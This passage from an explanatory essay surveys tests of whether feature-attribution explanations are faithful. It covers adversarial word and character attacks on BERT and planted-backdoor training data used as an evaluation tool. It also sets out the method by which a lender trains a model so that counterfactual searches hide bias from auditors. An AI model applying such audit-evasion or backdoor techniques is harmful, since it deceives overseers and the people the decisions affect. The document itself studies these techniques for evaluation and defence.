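d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is a rank correlation. Identical rankings have τ = 1 and a distance of 0, reversed rankings have τ = −1 and a distance of 1, and unrelated rankings have a distance of about 0.5. Because an edit can change how many pieces the model splits a text into, Manna and Sett use a version of τ that can compare rankings of different lengths.

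They use three attacks:

- The word attack follows TextFooler but accepts looser synonyms.
- The character attack ranks words by how much the output changes when an "unknown word" marker replaces them, then misspells the highest-ranked ones.
- The invariance attack changes names, places and numbers, which should not affect the prediction.

The table shows their results for BERT on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Higher is better in every column.

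| Method | Word attack | Character attack | Invariance attack | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

LIME and SHAP do well on both kinds of test. Gradient times input does nearly as well on adversarial sensitivity but has a comprehensiveness of only 0.22. The plain gradient has a better comprehensiveness score, 0.36, but by far the lowest adversarial sensitivity. Manna and Sett conclude that the gradient and integrated gradients are not sensitive enough. They regard adversarial sensitivity as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so testing for it can rule a method out but can't show that it is faithful.

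The tests excluded gradient-based attacks such as HotFlip because these would share a mechanism with some of the explanations being tested. This was sensible, but some circularity remains. The word attack finds its targets by deleting each word in turn, and LIME and SHAP also remove words, so these two methods may have an advantage.

Some of the figures rest on little evidence. Manna and Sett report that BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.4% before the attacks and 99.4% after the invariance attack. An attack cannot raise accuracy, so the second figure must measure something else, perhaps the share of texts on which the attack failed. If so, the invariance results depend on fewer than 1% of the sentences. On a dataset of hateful and harmless tweets, BERT was right only 54% of the time, so there was little useful reasoning to explain.

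The 70% threshold is partly a safeguard against off-distribution inputs, but a model can also assign high confidence to such inputs, as it did with the one-word Tesla question.

### When the prediction flips but the model's rule does not

Adversarial sensitivity assumes that when a prediction flips, the model's reasoning has changed. A linear model is a counterexample. The lender who uses the score 4a + 3b approves an applicant with a = 1 and b = 2, who scores 10, and rejects one with a = −1 and b = 1, who scores −1. The gradient of the score is (4, 3) for both applicants, which describes the model exactly. But because the two explanations are identical, the distance between them is zero, the worst possible result on this test.

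The result also depends on which output the method explains. It can explain the approval score both times, or it can explain whichever class the model predicts, which reverses the signs for the rejected applicant. With only two features, the rankings are either identical or reversed:

| Method | Approved applicant | Rejected applicant, approval score | Distance | Rejected applicant, rejection score | Distance |
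|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 0 | (−4, −3) | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (4, 6) | (−4, 3) | 0 | (4, −3) | 1 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradient (BIG) | (6.4, 3.6) | (−0.64, −0.36) | 1 | (0.64, 0.36) | 0 |

Each method gives correct information about this model, and each gets either the best or the worst possible score depending on the choice of output.

The SST-2 distances above 0.5 mean that the attack partly reversed the ranking, which is surprising when most of the words stayed the same. This may have happened because the methods explained the predicted class each time. If so, a flip between two classes would turn evidence for the old class into evidence against the new one, and the ranking would reverse even if every word kept its role. The effect should be weaker with more than two classes, because the new class is not simply the opposite of the old one.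 On AG News, which has several topics, the word-attack scores were lower than on SST-2: 0.64 for LIME, 0.62 for SHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients times input. The plain gradient would not show the effect if it ranked words by the size of the gradient and ignored the sign. This explanation is only a guess from the pattern of scores, but one could easily check it by explaining both classes on the unedited text and seeing whether those rankings are just as far apart.

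The test also needs a control for noise. A method that ranked words at random would score about 0.5, far above the plain gradient's score. Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58 for every model, dataset and attack, roughly the same as random ranking. A control could measure the distance after an edit of the same size that does not flip the prediction. Comparing the two distances would show how much of the change is related to the flip.

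Manna and Sett's premise is more reasonable for explanations that report contributions. Income added 4 points to the approved applicant's score and took 4 from the rejected applicant's. The reasons for the two decisions therefore differed, even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

There is a formal argument for using the gradient in explanations that describe the rule. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call an attribution qualitatively faithful if the sign of each score matches the direction in which the feature moves the output, and quantitatively faithful if the sizes of the scores are proportional to the changes in output. They prove that, for smooth classifiers with continuous features, any method with the best achievable guarantee about signs is qualitatively equivalent to the gradient. They also prove that any method with proportional scores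 for these classifiers is either equivalent to the gradient or based on a worse approximation of the classifier. They add that attributions should be robust only where the model is robust.

Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe the decision boundary. A linear boundary has the same normal vector everywhere, so explanations of inputs on either side of it should match. By this standard, adversarial sensitivity can penalise a method for correctly giving the same explanation on both sides.

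However, Potyka and colleagues' guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood of the input. The gradient in the small loan network meets their local definition of faithfulness, even though the nearest rejected application differs mostly in its shorter tenure. Their theorems also do not show that the gradient is faithful on film reviews, because words are not continuous features. Potyka and colleagues attribute much of the gradient's poor reputation to its use on discrete data.

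### Outputs that training never shaped

Critics often object that removal tests can't show whether the score fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues are unconvinced, because for a particular trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the output.

Hase and colleagues object that such explanations do not contain the information people expect, which is what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, and on settings that the designer chose. They call these explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that communicate something other than what people take them to mean.

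Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a mask marker that never appeared in training. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but give the marker alone 0.5 and 0.8. The importance of "good", measured as the drop in probability, is then 0.4 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

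Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add, during training, a masked copy of every text that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the words. Because the model has trained on masked text, its response to such text depends much more on what it learned. The change lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, from 2023, measured how unusual the altered images in such tests are. On CIFAR-10, a detector flagged 10% of ordinary test images as off-distribution. It flagged 64% of images missing the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, and nearly all images showing only those pixels on a black background. Such alterations can severely distort test results. For example, a network that looks for security flaws in program code lost 72% of its score when the experimenters deleted the 20% of words that the gradient ranked highest, but 88% when they deleted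 random words. The paper suggests that removal can act as an accidental adversarial attack.

Hase and colleagues' objection also applies to deliberate attacks. An attacked photograph is much closer to a real one than a photograph with holes in it is, but ordinary training doesn't determine how a network responds to adversarial noise either. One could retrain the network from different random weights and check whether the same perturbation still flips the prediction. If it doesn't, the explanation may still be faithful to the network that made the decision, but it would mislead a reader who took it to show what the network had learned from the data.

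### Planted backdoors

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* proposes three trend-based tests to avoid off-distribution inputs. Two use a backdoor, a pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. In the image experiments, the pattern was a small white square in the corner, which the experimenters added to 5% of the training images along with the chosen label.

- Save copies of a network while it learns the backdoor. As the network becomes more likely to give the chosen answer, the explanation's top 10% of pixels should cover more of the square.
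- Show a network that has learned the backdoor images with 10% to 100% of the square. Again, coverage should rise with the probability of the chosen answer.
- Save copies of a network during ordinary training. The explanations should change a lot while the loss is changing quickly, then settle down as it levels off.

Each score is the correlation between the two trends. Of ten popular methods, three did best on small photographs: integrated gradients (average correlation 0.62), a smoothed and squared variant of it (0.71), and occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the image (0.71). Removal tests on the same data had barely distinguished the methods from random selection.

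Planted evidence is an improvement, but a correlation can be misleading here. A method whose coverage of the square grows from 1% to 2% in step with the network's probability would get a perfect score while missing nearly all of the square. The tests can also disagree. In the paper's illustrations, the plain gradient has a correlation of 0.98 while a network learns the backdoor, but −0.88 as more of the square appears. A white square may also favour integrated gradients, because with a black baseline the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness. This can't fully explain the method's success, because it also did well on film reviews, where the backdoor was a sentence.

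None of the ten methods was based on an attack, but a backdoor would be a good way to test one that was. When an image with the square gets the chosen answer, the experimenter knows that the square caused it. An attack could restore the original label by altering the square or by adding static elsewhere. If it usually added static elsewhere, that would be direct evidence that the smallest change that flips the label can miss what the network relied on. In the closest experiment so far, Ross and colleagues planted a phrase in reading questions.

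### Counterfactuals that a lender can rig

The experiments so far assume that the model's owner is not trying to deceive anyone. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) consider a lender who wants to favour men but has to pass an audit. The auditor runs a counterfactual search on rejected men and women and compares how much each group would have to change to get a loan.

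Methods such as Wachter's follow the slope of a loss function from the applicant's record, so they can get stuck at a nearby solution when a better one exists. The lender exploits this in two stages:

1. Train the model together with a small shift δ, so that adding δ to the record of a rejected man gets him approved. Keep the model accurate on the ordinary data.
2. Fix δ and continue training. A search from the real records should now find equally costly changes for men and women, while a search from a man's shifted record should find a cheap one.

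The second stage requires calculating how the search's result depends on the model's weights. Slack and colleagues derive this from the fact that the slope of the search's loss is zero at its solution, so the lender doesn't need to know how the auditor's search works internally.

"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" reports tests of four search methods on loan and violent-crime data. When the input records were shifted slightly, the changes that the favoured group needed for a better outcome became 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of model accuracy. In the paper's loan illustration, after half a year was added to a man's age, the search found a much smaller change that would get his loan approved. An auditor who explained only the real records would conclude that the lender treated men and women equally.

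Each counterfactual that the auditor finds may still describe a change that reverses the decision, but the claim that no much smaller change would do so is false. Manipulation therefore exploits the gap between the smallest change that reverses the decision and the smallest one that a search finds.

Slack and colleagues found that searches were harder to manipulate when they started from noisy versions of the record, used fewer features or explained a simpler model. A verifier offers better protection if the network is small enough. It doesn't follow gradients, so the lender can't steer it into a poor solution. If it claims that no change within a certain distance would lead to approval, a single such change would disprove the claim.

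### Stability when the network's output stays the same

Researchers have recently moved away from looking for a single test. Kiourti and colleagues argue that stability tests often fail to distinguish an unstable explanation from an unstable network. In one of their examples, changing each pixel at random by up to 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the altered images. If explanations change under such noise, the network may be the cause.

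They therefore compare explanations only across inputs to which the network responds similarly. If g(x) is the attribution for an image x, their measure is

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖, over images x̃ with |s(x) − s(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where s is the score of the predicted class and both sizes use L2. A lower value means a more stable explanation. To produce the images x̃, they train a separate generator for every image, which takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph. (The formula they print for training the generator penalises images whose score has dropped by less than δ, which is the opposite of what they describe.)

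The measure was tested on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with a well-trained and a poorly trained network for each. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but an older measure that uses nearby training images did not. On the small photographs, for example, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the poorly trained one.

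A consistent ranking does not mean the measure tracks faithfulness. The formula does not put attributions on a common scale, so a method that produces small numbers will look stable, and one that returns the same map for every image gets a perfect score. Kiourti and colleagues also measured how well attributions predict the effect of removing sets of pixels. The smoothed gradient, their second most stable method, predicted these effects worst. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but predicted them better.

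Two inputs can also get the same score for different reasons. Under 4a + 3b, applicants with (a, b) = (1, 2) and (2.5, 0) both score 10. Gradient times input gives (4, 6) for the first and (10, 0) for the second, correctly showing that a and b contributed differently to the two scores, but the stability measure counts this difference as a fault if δ and ρ allow the comparison. The gradient is (4, 3) for both, so it is perfectly stable by this measure, but because it is constant, it can also have the worst possible adversarial sensitivity.

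The restriction on outputs is the useful part of this work for attack-based explanations. Measuring the stability of Greedy-AS only on altered images that get nearly the same scores as the originals would help separate the method's instability from the network's.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues reduce faithfulness to two conditions, agreement and validity, which they define for a stated set of changes to the input or to the model's internal values. Agreement requires the explanation to predict what each change will do. If Δ is the actual change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

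|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for a chosen tolerance ξ. Validity requires the changes to be of a kind that the model saw in training, or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

Madsen and colleagues think that gradients fail on agreement and ordinary removal methods fail on validity. The company they work for builds language models designed to meet these conditions, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the definitions are precise enough for others to apply.

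In the small loan network, the applicant's gradient of (1, 0) predicts that shortening her tenure would not change her score. Cutting her tenure from 2 years to 0.27 lowers the score by 3.65, so the gradient is wrong by that amount. BIG assigns exactly 3.65 to tenure, so it predicts this change correctly. An attack improves agreement here because it finds the part of the model's behaviour that matters for the decision and that the gradient does not capture.

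A flipping change on its own satisfies agreement only in an uninformative way, because the search has already confirmed that this change reverses the prediction. It doesn't show how the model would respond to half the change, or to a change in only one of the features. An explainer who wants evidence of agreement should derive predictions about untested changes from the explanation and then check them, as Jeanneret and colleagues did when they photographed a person with and without a frown.

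Validity is the harder condition for attacks to meet. An ordinary network is not trained on attacked inputs. Adversarial training includes them, much as Hase and colleagues' method includes masked texts, but only within the training radius ε. Wherever that training succeeds, no change within ε flips the prediction, so the smallest change that does lies outside the region the training covered. Increasing ε doesn't solve this, because wherever training succeeds at the larger radius, the smallest flipping change lies beyond that radius too. The claim that no flip exists within ε is easier to support, because it concerns only inputs inside that region, and a verifier can sometimes prove it.

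### Matching the test to the claim

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. The survey traces many of these disagreements to assumptions built into the methods, such as the choice of baseline, and concludes that every method makes such assumptions.

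Shanklin and colleagues similarly find that eight common tests of faithfulness do not all check the same claim. Some check whether attributions predict changes in the score, others whether the prediction depends on the selected features, and others whether those features are enough to support it. They break each test down into the altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the text with a copy that lacks the selected words and assesses how far the score falls.

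They conclude that an explanation is faithful if it is accurate about the model's behaviour, but that a heat map or a list of words doesn't specify which claim about that behaviour it makes. Choosing a test therefore requires deciding what the explanation is for. This account of why tests disagree is convincing, though it covers only feature attributions and selected sets of features, and leaves out tests that retrain the model.

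Attack-based tests do not fit their scheme directly, because one of its rules forbids a test from using the model's outputs to choose which altered inputs to compare, and attacks choose inputs that way. But for a classifier with two classes, a guarantee within a fixed distance seems to fit. The test can check whether every allowed input within that distance keeps the original prediction, and report the worst result instead of the average. An attack then gives an imperfect estimate of that worst result.

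Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. They examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant and divides it among the factors. The official interpretation of the rule governing these notices lists comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score as one acceptable method. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this, together with the notices' purpose of helping people to qualify, favours a reference near the decision boundary. An adversarial attack finds such a reference, so the legal setting supports using one more clearly than anything in the dispute over photographs does.

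They also give an example in which the bank's procedure could mislead. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 of the joint 4 points to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. But fixing either interacting factor would remove 4 points, more than fixing either factor in the notice.

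Suppose this applicant is 3.5 points over the limit. An L0 attack, which minimizes the number of factors changed, would fix either her credit history or her credit use, a remedy that the notice omits. If a penalty instead applied when either of two factors was bad, an attack could change both together, whereas a test that replaces one factor at a time would find no effect. But the attack's result would still be an incomplete notice. For this applicant, it would include only one of the two interacting factors, chosen arbitrarily, and leave out her missed payments. The official interpretation forbids lenders from excluding any factor that was a principal reason for the decision.
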